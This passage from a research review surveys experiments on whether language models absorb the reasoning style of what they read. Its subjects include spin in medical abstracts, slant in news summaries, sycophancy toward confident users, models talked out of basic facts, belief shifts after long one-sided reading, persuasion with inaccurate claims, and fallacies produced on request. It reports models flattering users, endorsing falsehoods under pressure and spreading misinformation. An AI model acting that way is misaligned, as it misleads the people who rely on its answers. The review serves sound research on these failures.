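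The excerpts may also have contained fewer false claims for the models to reject. Fact-checkers had investigated each of the claims taken from AVeriTeC and found it false, but a conspiracist excerpt may contain no checkable false claim. One example of overriding suspicion says that carbon dioxide has risen from 280 to 400 parts per million, then makes fun of anyone who calls this a crisis. Those concentrations are roughly right, so a model that only corrects false statements would have little to correct. As Bates and colleagues acknowledge, the fact-checked claims are also more likely than the excerpts to have appeared in the models' training data.

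The excerpts are also longer than the claims, with 80 to 120 words rather than a single sentence. The researchers admit that they can't fully separate the effect of length from that of conspiracist reasoning. They argue that length alone can't explain why DeepSeek treated the two kinds of text so differently while Claude deflected them about equally often. But models may differ in how they react to length, just as they may with conspiracist reasoning.

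Even without these problems, the task didn't require a model to reason for itself. The model had no new evidence to weigh and no question to answer, so its output can't show whether it had picked up a habit.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could write two 100-word passages for each fact-checked claim. Both would make the claim and mention the same studies against it, but one would treat the studies as part of a plot and the other would dispute them on their merits. If models complied more often with the first, the reasoning itself would be making them less likely to refuse. If they complied equally with both but refused the bare claim, length or form would be the better explanation.

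The instruction should vary too. A model could be asked to rewrite each passage, to rewrite it and correct any errors, or to say whether it is right. If the framing survived only the first request, the model was probably just following the instruction. If the model corrected the claim under the second request but kept the sentences about a plot, it would have kept the framing while rejecting the claim. The third request would show how the model argues in its own voice, and a later question about the bakery would test whether the framing carries over.

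### Spin in medical research

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, used texts that come close to this kind of matching. They studied spin, which in medical research means making a treatment look better than the results justify. Their main material was 30 abstracts from cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant benefit on its main measures, but all the abstracts were worded to suggest one. For an earlier study, other researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length and hiding the treatment names.

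Yun and colleagues had 22 models summarise both versions in language suitable for a fifth-grader. Three models then read the summaries and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients. The average rating was 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rater, when the original abstract contained spin. The difference depended more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. No people rated the summaries, so the size of the effect on human readers is unknown.

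A summary is supposed to follow its source, so the models' obedience could also explain this result. Obedience is a less likely explanation in another part of the study, where the 22 models read the abstracts and gave their own ratings. On average, they rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The difference was 0.71 points among cancer experts who had read the same abstracts in the earlier study. Ratings record only conclusions, so the difference shows a shift in the models' beliefs but doesn't show that they had started to argue like the abstracts.

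The models were swayed by spin even though they could often detect it. On average they correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time, but even the best detectors were more affected than the experts. When the prompt asked the models to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the difference in ratings between the two versions fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling them the correct answer instead reduced it only to 1.94.

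These results are less clear on 150 further abstracts from other fields of medicine, for which GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. The models' own ratings of the two versions differed by 1.99 points, and giving the models the labels they had produced didn't reduce this difference. For the summaries, the difference was between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Yun and colleagues think the effects were smaller because a model rather than an expert had removed the spin.

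The abstracts with and without spin were matched for length, but they didn't always report the same facts. One trial tested an addition to a standard examination of the cervix. The version with spin reports that the addition raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 14.4% among women whose earlier results were mildly abnormal. The version without spin reports a rate for the whole trial, which rose from 19.9% to 21.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o Mini gave the treatment 7 out of 10 after reading the version with spin and 3 after reading the one without. A model that sees only the version with spin can't restore the missing figure, so its summary may be misleading even if it is faithful to the abstract. The model could still warn that the result applies to only some of the women, and scoring summaries for such warnings would be a better test of epistemic style.

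### Slant in news summaries

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the built-in summarising features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, with no extra instructions, to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles. They had another model place each article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

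The browsers gave neutral summaries to 94.7% of the neutral articles, and less slanted summaries to about 31% of the slanted ones. They toned down other features more often, reducing anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and personal tone in 73% of those that had it. This fits the idea that wording is easier to remove than the selection of facts, although the scales differ too much for a strict comparison. A five-point scale will also miss small reductions in slant. The model's judgements of slant matched human labels 80% of the time, so some of the apparent changes are probably errors.

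The browsers also differed a good deal. Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Comet did so for about 20% of both. If such differences come from how each company designed its product, a summary of a slanted text doesn't have to keep the slant. But these summaries mostly kept the articles' claims too. In an average summary, the article supported 83% of the sentences and contradicted only 2.5%. The slant they kept may therefore just be part of summarizing the articles accurately.

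Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that framing usually survives. According to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models tested changed the framing of interviews and product reviews, for example from neutral to negative, in only 14.5% to 16% of summaries. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) gave models academic texts about Covid-19 treatments, including texts that promoted unapproved drugs, and found that the answers resembled the texts in vocabulary and general meaning. However, the basic prompt told the models to use only the texts provided, and the researchers didn't examine the answers' style of argument, so the results are evidence that the models copied wording and followed instructions.

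Framing in a summary doesn't always come from the source. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares 27 systems' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles with summaries written by people. For one article, the human summary listed the meats that South African shops had sold as burgers and sausages, while one system's summary described a growing scandal. People used framing like this in about 53% of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the larger models used it more often. Studies of summaries therefore also need a neutral text for comparison.

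### Replies that correct and affirm

A model has more freedom in how it argues when it answers a question than when it rewrites a text. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. Some questions were neutral and others took the theory for granted, such as one asking why the CIA had killed President Kennedy. The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 78% of their replies to the leading questions and 73% of their replies to the neutral ones. The leading questions therefore didn't make the replies more conspiracist, but a one-line question contains hardly any reasoning for a model to pick up.

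Grok-2 Mini rejected a conspiracy theory but still handled evidence the way conspiracists do. After saying that it had debunked the theory that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, it suggested how to explore the theory further and listed websites that promote it, along with some criticisms of them. FitzGerald and colleagues compare this to the conspiracist advice to do your own research. The other chatbots rarely did this, and Grok did it most consistently in its joking "Fun Mode", so Grok's default manner is a more likely cause than the question.

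*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a more common mixture, in which models correct a false statement and affirm it in the same reply. The researchers took false statements from exam questions and wrote prompts about them in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, a professor or a student preparing for an exam mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or reading suggestions. In others, the user asked whether the statement was true.

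Instead of giving each reply a single label, the researchers used a model to mark individual phrases in the replies of seven models. There were four categories:

- explicit refutation, such as saying that the statement is false
- indirect pushback, such as calling it an oversimplification
- praise, such as calling it insightful
- confirmation, such as saying that a source supports it

Native speakers checked samples in each language. The marking model agreed with them fairly well, and chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.67 for Yoruba to 0.78 for English.

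When the user was looking for information, 65.3% of the replies pushed back in some way and 29.4% both pushed back and affirmed, so about 45% of the replies that pushed back also contained some affirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two most often, in 60.1% of its replies. Most models tended to put the affirmation first. The replies averaged nearly 47 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback.

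These mixtures can leave readers with the wrong idea. In one experiment, 300 people rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only replies with explicit refutation and no affirmation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after reading those replies, participants rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time. Among Chinese speakers, however, ratings fell significantly only after replies that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly.

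Agreement with the user is the better explanation for the affirmation. It can't have come from the style of a source, because the prompts contained only a statement, with no argument for it. The models pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. They pushed back more when the researchers started the reply with "Wait a minute", but the models then sometimes objected to true statements.

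The study's method of labeling phrases separately would still be useful for measuring style transfer, because a single label for a whole reply, such as "equivocated," can hide both a correction and the framing around it. Suppose a model reads the suspicious article about the flu vaccine and replies, "There is no good evidence that it causes fatigue, though it is telling that every trial has had to deny it." An annotator would label the first half as explicit refutation and the second as immunity to evidence.

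## Persuasive messages and long one-sided reading

Studies of persuasion put a claim in a model's context and check whether the model accepts it. The messages range from a single false sentence to an 80,000-word book. Some experiments keep the claim fixed and vary how the message presents it, as a test of style transfer must. But nearly all of them score only the model's answer, often a single word, so they measure changes in the model's belief rather than its style.

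### One false fact in nineteen forms

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) introduces EoBench, a benchmark built from 3,462 facts. It pairs each fact with a false alternative, such as London as the capital of France, and expresses the alternative in 19 forms, for a total of 65,778 items. The forms differ in grammar, source, certainty and tone. They include a command to remember that London is the capital, a citation of the World Factbook, a report of what someone's brother believes, and a sentence in the voice of an adult talking to a small child.

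After reading one of these, a model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about Paris and one about London. It followed the context if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and followed its memory if it did the reverse:

context-following rate = replies that follow the context / (replies that follow the context + replies that follow memory)

Du and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the facts. Six forms ranked significantly higher than chance across the models: child-directed language, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked significantly lower: counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief, weak claims ("might be") and questions ("Isn't London the capital?").

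Some of this may be good reading comprehension. "Suppose London is the capital of France" invites the model to answer on that assumption. A sentence about what a brother believes leaves open that he is wrong, and a counterfactual sentence implies that London isn't the capital. Du and colleagues say the content is constant across the forms, but several forms never assert the false fact. The results for formal language and appeals to authority are easier to interpret because those forms do assert it. Authority is also the closest of the six forms to epistemic style, since it concerns where a claim comes from.

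Another weakness of the rate is that it excludes replies that fit neither pattern, such as "yes" to both cities. If "might be London" produces more of these replies than other forms do, the rates for different forms come from different sets of facts. The same selection problem arises when an experimenter analyses only the replies that reject a claim.

Larger Gemma and Llama models followed the context less than smaller ones, while the instruction-tuned Qwen models followed it often at every size. Instruction tuning usually reduced context-following, although it raised the rate by 18.1% for Qwen3-8B. Du and colleagues attribute the usual reduction to models attending more to instructions in their context after instruction tuning, but that would seem to increase context-following. Another possible reason, based on the hidden-writer model, is that a base model given text saying London is the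 capital of France should predict that the same writer will keep saying so, whereas a chatbot starts with a strong prior that its own replies will be accurate.

### How certain the user sounds

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how far a model's answer follows a user's opinion when the user gives no reasons for it. They took 500 items from each of three collections: moral disputes from an internet forum, pairs of answers to compare, and contested questions such as whether video games make children smarter. To each item they added a remark favouring one answer or its opposite, for example "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". For one answer chosen as the reference:

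S = log₁₀ [(share choosing it when nudged toward it + 0.000001) / (share choosing it when nudged away + 0.000001)]

If a model chooses the reference answer 60% of the time when nudged toward it and 30% when nudged away, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A model that ignores the remarks scores 0.

Most of the scores for the six models were positive. On the moral disputes, the averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. More certain remarks generally had more effect. In Bhalla and Gligorić's full results, the score for imperatives, such as "Consider that it is certainly the case", rose with each step in certainty in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, compared with 10 for plain statements, although they say that it did so for imperatives in every model.

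The highest scores depend heavily on the tiny constant in the formula. Mistral scored 5.97 when strongly worded imperatives nudged it toward or away from one of two answers, the reference answer. It could score that high only if it never chose the reference answer when nudged away from it. If it had chosen that answer for just one of the 500 items, the score would have been about 2.7.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic did not work reliably, and it made Llama more sycophantic. A prompt that asked them to consider the opposite remark, with ten worked examples, worked better. In each example, the model gives its first view, says what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, judges which side general knowledge supports, says what it would answer if it ignored the user, and then decides. On the contested questions, Llama's score for moderately certain remarks fell from 0.97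 to 0.07. Gemma still scored 0.37 for the most certain remarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and scored −0.37, so it chose the reference answer less than half as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. The examples may encourage this overcorrection, since the first view in all ten contradicts the user's remark.

The prompt asks for this way of reasoning, so the experiment shows only that a requested style can change a model's answers.

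Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether the prompt made a model ignore evidence. For 100 of the contested questions, Claude Sonnet wrote one paragraph of evidence for "yes" and another for "no". With the prompt in place and a remark favouring "yes", the model being tested answered "yes" 42% to 43% of the time without evidence, 57% to 59% after supporting evidence and 28% to 32% after opposing evidence. The pattern was similar when the remark favoured "no". The model still responded to evidence, but there was no comparison without the prompt, so we can't tell whether the prompt weakened that response.

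Each of those paragraphs was one-sided. The paragraph in favour of fracking described jobs and energy exports but not earthquakes or polluted water, which were covered in the paragraph against it. Bhalla and Gligorić treat the resulting shift as legitimate updating, while other researchers treat a shift after one-sided reading as a weakness. We can't tell which it is from the answers alone. A "yes" handles the evidence better if the reply also mentions that the model has read only one side.

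### One-sided and fallacious arguments

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models three to seven plain one-sentence arguments for one side of 30 political, historical and religious questions. When asked whether it agreed with the favoured side, Llama 3.3 70B did on 3% of the questions without the arguments and on 47% after reading them in a single paragraph. Equally one-sided arguments borrowed from other questions were less effective, which suggests that the content of the arguments mattered, not only their one-sidedness.

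Cisneros-Velarde also takes the result as evidence against sycophancy, but the swap doesn't rule out sycophancy. Replacing five arguments for a policy with five about something else removes evidence of which answer the user probably wants.

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models resist bad arguments for false answers, using a benchmark called LoFa. One argument is that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide (the correct answer is oxygen). The benchmark has 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 arguments, each using one of ten fallacies. A trial went ahead only if the model first answered correctly and then did not adopt the false answer when it was stated without an argument. The model then read up to three arguments containing the same fallacy and answered the question again after each.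 The score is the percentage of these trials in which the model had not switched to a wrong answer after three arguments, with expressions of uncertainty counted as resistance.

| | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 62 | 26 | 59 |
| **Llama-3.1-405B** | 77 | 29 | 80 |
| **GPT-4** | 84 | 80 | 67 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 89 | 87 | 80 |

These are average scores on four sets of questions. Some differ from the published averages, which for GPT-4 mostly repeat its scores on a single set. All four models are now old.

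Equivocation, using a word in two senses, was the most effective fallacy against the Llama models, and a much larger model was hardly better at resisting it. Shen and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to distraction and distortion than to flawed reasoning, but this difference comes mainly from equivocation and from straw men, which misrepresent an opponent's view. Red herrings, a standard form of distraction, were among the least effective fallacies against the larger models.

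The screening is well designed because it takes place before the model receives any fallacy, so it can't favour one fallacy over another. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the fallacies, because the arguments mixed true facts from Wikipedia with facts that a model had made up to support each false answer. A tested model that accepted a false answer may have done so because of the made-up facts, and might have accepted it if a valid argument had contained them. Comparing each fallacious argument with a valid one built on the same facts would separate the effect of the fallacy from that of the facts.

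Having GPT-4 reason before answering raised its resistance by 7% to 13% for most fallacies but lowered it by 1.87% for appeals to authority. Shen and colleagues didn't score that reasoning, so a trial would have counted as a success even if GPT-4 had kept the right answer by misrepresenting the argument against it.

### Before and after a debate or a book

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied much longer contexts in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again.

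The experiments used four tasks. In the debate task, two models that disagreed argued for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. Both tasks used safety questions and moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let a street performance go ahead without all its permits. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words of one of 14 political works, seven conservative and seven progressive, and summarised it. In the research task, it searched the web for material about one of the works and summarised what it found. Before and after reading or research, the model chose a side on 51 political issues, such as a ban on single-use plastics.

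The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments that cited facts.

| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
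| **Grok 4** | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The first two columns aren't comparable with the last two, because the questions were different and the researchers picked questions on which the two models disagreed. A model's answers may be less settled on such questions than on most.

Some answers would have changed even if the models had read nothing, since models don't always answer the same question the same way. Geng and colleagues tested whether the average share of changed answers was above zero, but a share can't be negative, so random inconsistency alone would produce a positive result. A better comparison would be to ask the models again after they had read a neutral book.

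The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, because the models generally moved toward the politics of what they had read. Grok 4 changed an average of 34% of its answers after a conservative work and 20% after a progressive one. When it rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its ratings moved an average of 56 points away from their starting side after it read *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme. The average movement was close to zero after each of the progressive works. Some opinions may have weakened while others hardened, but part of the 20% change after progressive works may also be inconsistency in the model's answers.

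In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng describes Grok as having been "trained" on the conservative texts, but it only read them.

### Length and repetition

In the persuasion task, the models' stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. For reading, Geng and colleagues compared the effects of about 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of four works that had already produced visible changes. Longer passages from the two conservative works generally produced more change, while answers changed early or not at all with the two progressive works.

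*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared paraphrases of one document with independent documents and found that the paraphrases were often nearly as persuasive to language models, even though they added no new evidence. A long one-sided book repeats itself a lot, so its repetition alone could shift a model's answers without changing how the model argues.

Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a book caused the shift by hiding the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each political issue. This did not consistently reduce the shift, so they conclude that the broader framing of the text causes it. This finding is the closest in their study to style transfer, because framing includes how a writer argues.

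But a conservative book with 200 sentences missing is still recognisably conservative. A model could infer its author's position on gun control and adopt it without adopting the author's way of handling evidence. The reverse test is also less clear-cut than the conclusion suggests. When Grok read only the most relevant sentences from the conservative works, ten sentences changed 76.7% of its answers. Fifty changed 90%, the same as the full text, so a few sentences on the subject were enough for Grok, at least on the ten issues tested.

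The reading task also required the model to summarise the parts that best captured the spirit of the document, so by the time it answered the political questions, its context also contained its own account of the author's views. The role-play experiments suggest that a model's own earlier words influence it more than someone else's do. Leaving out the summary for half of the models would show how much of the shift came from reading the document and how much from writing the summary.

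### What the models chose to do

Geng and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour. In one scenario, a model at a border checkpoint had tools to list applicants, inspect applications and record decisions. It denied entry to a French business traveller who had no documents, and another model labelled this as support for stricter immigration controls. That label is doubtful, because someone who favours open immigration might still enforce a rule about documents.

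Behaviour and stated answers often changed by different amounts. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40% of its actions but only 24.9% of its stated answers, while GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its actions and 54.7% of its answers. Geng and colleagues see this as a partial mismatch between beliefs and behaviour.

Inconsistency may again explain some of the change. Gemini changed 23% to 33% of its actions after each of the 14 works, whatever the work's politics, which looks more like a steady rate of random change than persuasion. Grok's results are harder to explain this way, because it changed 70% of its actions after reading Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative* and 10% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*.

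### Sustained pressure

The questions in the debates and the political survey have no agreed answers, so changing sides on them may be reasonable. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) instead tried to talk models out of things that hardly anyone doubts: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, using up to 20 kinds of pressure in one conversation but no evidence about the Earth or the Moon. The pressure included emotional appeals, such as asking the model to trust a friend, and philosophical arguments, such as that a model can't know anything because it only repeats its training data.

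Sokol and colleagues found ways to make every model they tested either endorse a false claim or suspend judgement about a true one. Emotional pressure was enough for the earlier models, but several of the later ones failed only after philosophical arguments or criticism of how they were arguing. The study counts a failure if it happened in at least one of five runs, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

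In some of these failures, the model may also have been following instructions, since one prompt told it to say plainly, with no caveats, that the true claim was false.

Unlike the other persuasion studies, this one describes how the models handled arguments. They held their position while they had a rebuttal and gave it up when they ran out. None of them took the sensible option of admitting that a sceptical argument is hard to answer while still maintaining that 2 + 2 = 4. The models could do this by default, or the conversation may have encouraged it, since the user kept insisting that every claim must be proved or dropped. Asking afterwards about an unrelated matter would help to distinguish the two explanations. If a model then refused to say why the bakery closed, on the grounds that it can't verify anything, it would have carried the user's scepticism over to a new topic.

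In one transcript, GPT-4o also argued for its new position. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, it began to explain away a classic piece of counterevidence, saying that ships fade into haze and distance rather than sink below the horizon. But Sokol and colleagues point out that the model may only have been working out what would follow if the claim were true.

### Equal answers, unequal responses to evidence

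Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, show with coin tosses that two identical answers can respond differently to new evidence. Suppose someone who starts with no idea how a coin is weighted sees k heads in n tosses. The probability they should give to heads on the next toss is:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With a uniform prior, the estimated probability that a coin lands heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. Four more heads raise the first estimate to 6/8, or 0.75, but the second only to 25/46, or about 0.54. Li and colleagues call the current estimate the content of a belief and the amount of evidence behind it the belief's weight. Nobody can tell the weight from the estimate alone, only from how far the estimate moves when new evidence arrives.

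The researchers gave nine models the same evidence as either a written-out sequence of tosses or a summary of the totals. The form should make no difference, but 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when the models read the sequence and as 9 to 151 when they read the summary. In five of the six models that the researchers could examine closely, a sequence and a summary that had produced the same estimate led to different estimates after the same 16 new tosses. When a model first wrote out the totals in its reasoning, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

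This result shows that the way a context presents evidence can change how a model responds to later evidence without changing its answer. An experimenter who compared only the answers would have missed the difference. The effect isn't style transfer, because neither form has an epistemic style for the model to pick up.

A persuasive message can make a model's reasoning worse without changing its answer. Suppose a model supports a ban on single-use plastics, then reads a careful report that shoppers in several cities switched to heavier bags and threw those away too. If it changes its mind, cites the report and says that lower total waste would change its mind back, it has changed its answer for a good reason. Suppose another model reads an angry article in favour of the ban and still supports it, but now says that any study finding a problem must have come from the plastics industry. Its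 reasoning has got worse, but a measure of belief shift would count only the first model as influenced, because the second model's answer is the same.

### Adding reasoning to the three-stage protocol

The protocol of Geng and colleagues could detect both kinds of change with a few additions. In their moral dilemma examples, they already ask the model for a reason before its answer, so a first step would be to score those reasons. However, in the same prompt they also tell the model not to hedge. A new version should drop that instruction because it discourages one sign of a careful style.

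In the first stage, the model would answer each question several times in separate conversations to show how much its answers and reasons vary on their own. Each question would come with the same mixed set of findings.

In the second stage, the model would read a collection of articles by one imaginary writer, without summarising them. Different versions would follow the crossed design, with a neutral collection of the same length for comparison. Varying the length from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens would show whether style needs more text than position to have an effect.

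In the third stage, the experimenter would make several copies of the conversation and put a different question to each, so that one answer couldn't influence the next. One copy would get the original question, another would get the original question with a new finding against the model's answer, and a third would get a question on a topic that none of the articles mentioned. The score for style would be:

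style change = (self-sealing share after the text − share before) − (share after the neutral text − share before)

Suppose this produced the following results (the numbers are invented):

| | Answers that changed | Self-sealing share before | Self-sealing share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful articles** | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Motivated articles** | 12% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **Neutral articles** | 8% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

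The careful articles changed the model's answers 22 percentage points more often than the neutral ones did, and the motivated articles 4 points more often. The style changes were −0.01 for the careful articles and 0.14 for the motivated ones. The motivated articles therefore did far more to change how the model argued, but someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the careful articles had nearly all the influence.

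The behavioural test could also measure reasoning. At the border checkpoint, the model could inspect an application before deciding, but the researchers scored only the decision. A record of its tool use would show whether it had looked at the evidence first. If a model inspected most applications before it read the motivated articles, but afterwards inspected only those it went on to approve, it would have adopted a double standard, which would be visible in the record whatever the model wrote.

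## Arguing an assigned side

Suppose a user asks a model for a speech against a new bus lane. The model cites two studies that found slower journeys, leaves out three that found faster ones, and accuses the council of hiding complaints. The request calls for a one-sided style, as a barrister's closing speech does. But if the user then asks why a local bakery closed, and the model again picks evidence for one side and makes accusations against anyone who disagrees, it has carried that style over to a question that doesn't call for it.

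### What developers permit

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly distinguishes sincere assertions, which express what the speaker believes, from performative ones, which both speaker and audience know don't express the speaker's beliefs. Its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so a model that writes a persuasive essay on request hasn't lied, even if it would reject the essay's conclusion when speaking for itself.

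OpenAI gets a similar result by ranking instructions. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives every rule a level of authority, and users can override the lower levels. For example, OpenAI says a user's request to be roasted should generally override the default rule against abuse. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, along with one about presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. The model should therefore be objective by default, but a user could ask it for a one-sided speech. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also told models to avoid steering users with an agenda.

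OpenAI has revised the document several times since. The August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another update in October, with clearer guidance on topics including human intent, oversight and memory.

These statements describe what models should do. Only experiments can show whether a model drops the advocate's manner when the speech is over.

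### Selecting facts for a client

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had models summarise court decisions for people in different legal roles, such as judges, prosecutors and attorneys. They scored which facts and which parts of the court's reasoning each summary included, and how favourable it was to the people involved. The models chose material that suited the role, even when the prompt also told them to be balanced.

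The balancing instruction makes simple obedience a weaker explanation here than for an ordinary one-sided speech. But naming a role is also a legitimate way to ask for relevant facts, since a prosecutor planning an appeal needs different facts from a judge looking for a precedent. The best test would be whether the model includes facts that are useful to the reader but bad for the reader's case. For example, a prosecutor needs to know that a witness changed her story, because the defence will mention it. A model that omits this from the prosecutor's summary is arguing the prosecutor's case instead of briefing the prosecutor.

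Cho and colleagues also warn that models may start to infer a user's role from earlier conversation. A user might mention that she works for the prosecution, then ask for a summary of another case for her students. If that summary favored the prosecution, the slant would be much closer to carry-over, because nobody had assigned the model a side. The slant could still be sycophancy, which the experimenter could check by varying the opinion she expresses.

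### More claims and less accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest study of models as persuaders. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 models. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies, including telling stories, reframing the issue in moral terms, and providing facts and evidence.

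The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 2.29 points further than the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can", compared with 1.37 points for the next-best strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a program to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose the most promising of at least twelve candidates at every turn. For two open models, this added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

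*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this research, reports that 15% to 40% of claims were probably misinformation, depending on the model, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. The models are therefore more likely to have made false claims because they needed a lot of material than because false claims worked better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders. The number of claims also helped predict which human persuaders did best, and limiting the AI's output reduced its persuasiveness to human levels.

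A model that has to keep producing claims for one side may run out of well-established ones and turn to doubtful ones. The inaccuracy would then come from the number of claims as much as from motivated reasoning. Researchers could separate the two by asking the same models for the same number of claims without assigning a side. Any remaining difference in accuracy would come from the advocacy.

A speech can leave out contrary evidence without containing a false statement, so accuracy doesn't measure selectivity. The number of claims might be more useful for detecting carry-over. A model that has just argued for a policy might answer the bakery question with twice as many claims as usual, all supporting one explanation. But interpreting that answer requires knowing how the model normally tries to persuade people. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) points out that little is known about the techniques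 models use unasked, because most research has explicitly told them to persuade.

### Fallacies on request

A user can also ask outright for a bad argument. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to deflect claims with one of three fallacies: whataboutism (raising someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking whoever made the claim), or a red herring. The 80 claims ranged from true ones, such as that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, to false ones, such as that the Earth is flat. Fifteen prompts presented the request in different ways, and two model judges scored the 23,990 replies.

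| | Refused | Added strong disclaimers | Named the fallacy | Plain fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 47.3% | 24.6% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 52.8% | 1.7% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 0.3% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| **Grok 4.3** | 0.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

The two middle columns overlap because a reply could both name a fallacy and disclaim it. Naming the fallacy separates performance from sincerity within the reply, since the model argues for the assigned side but labels the fallacy in its own voice.

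However, the prompt may also call for the label. One set of prompts asked for examples that a debate coach could show to students, and 89% to 99% of the replies named the fallacy, depending on the model. A teacher who wants an example of whataboutism will expect to see the word. These prompts made up a fifth of the test but produced more than nine tenths of the replies in which DeepSeek named a fallacy. When the prompts asked for a deflection without mentioning any fallacy, Grok's share of plain fallacies rose from 64.4% to 98.7% and GPT-5.5's rose from 9.1% to 48.9%, while Claude refused more often instead.

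Refusals also depended on the wording. GPT-5.5 refused 33% of the plain requests, none of the debate coach's, and all of those in which someone running a political campaign asked for a named fallacy. Whether the claim was true made little difference in this test. On average, the models refused 27.1% of requests to deflect true claims and 25.5% of requests to deflect false ones. Claude declined eight times saying that the claim was true, but such replies were very rare.

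When Claude and GPT-5.5 wrote a fallacy at all, it was probably nearly always the one requested. Kanke reports that they often wrote a different one, but this looks like a mistake. The published rates at which they produced the right fallacy, 52.7% and 42.2%, are almost identical to the shares of fallacy requests they didn't refuse, which work out at 52.6% and 41.8%, so the calculation probably counted refusals as mismatches. No human readers checked the judges' labels, and the judges agreed least reliably about disclaimers and red herrings.

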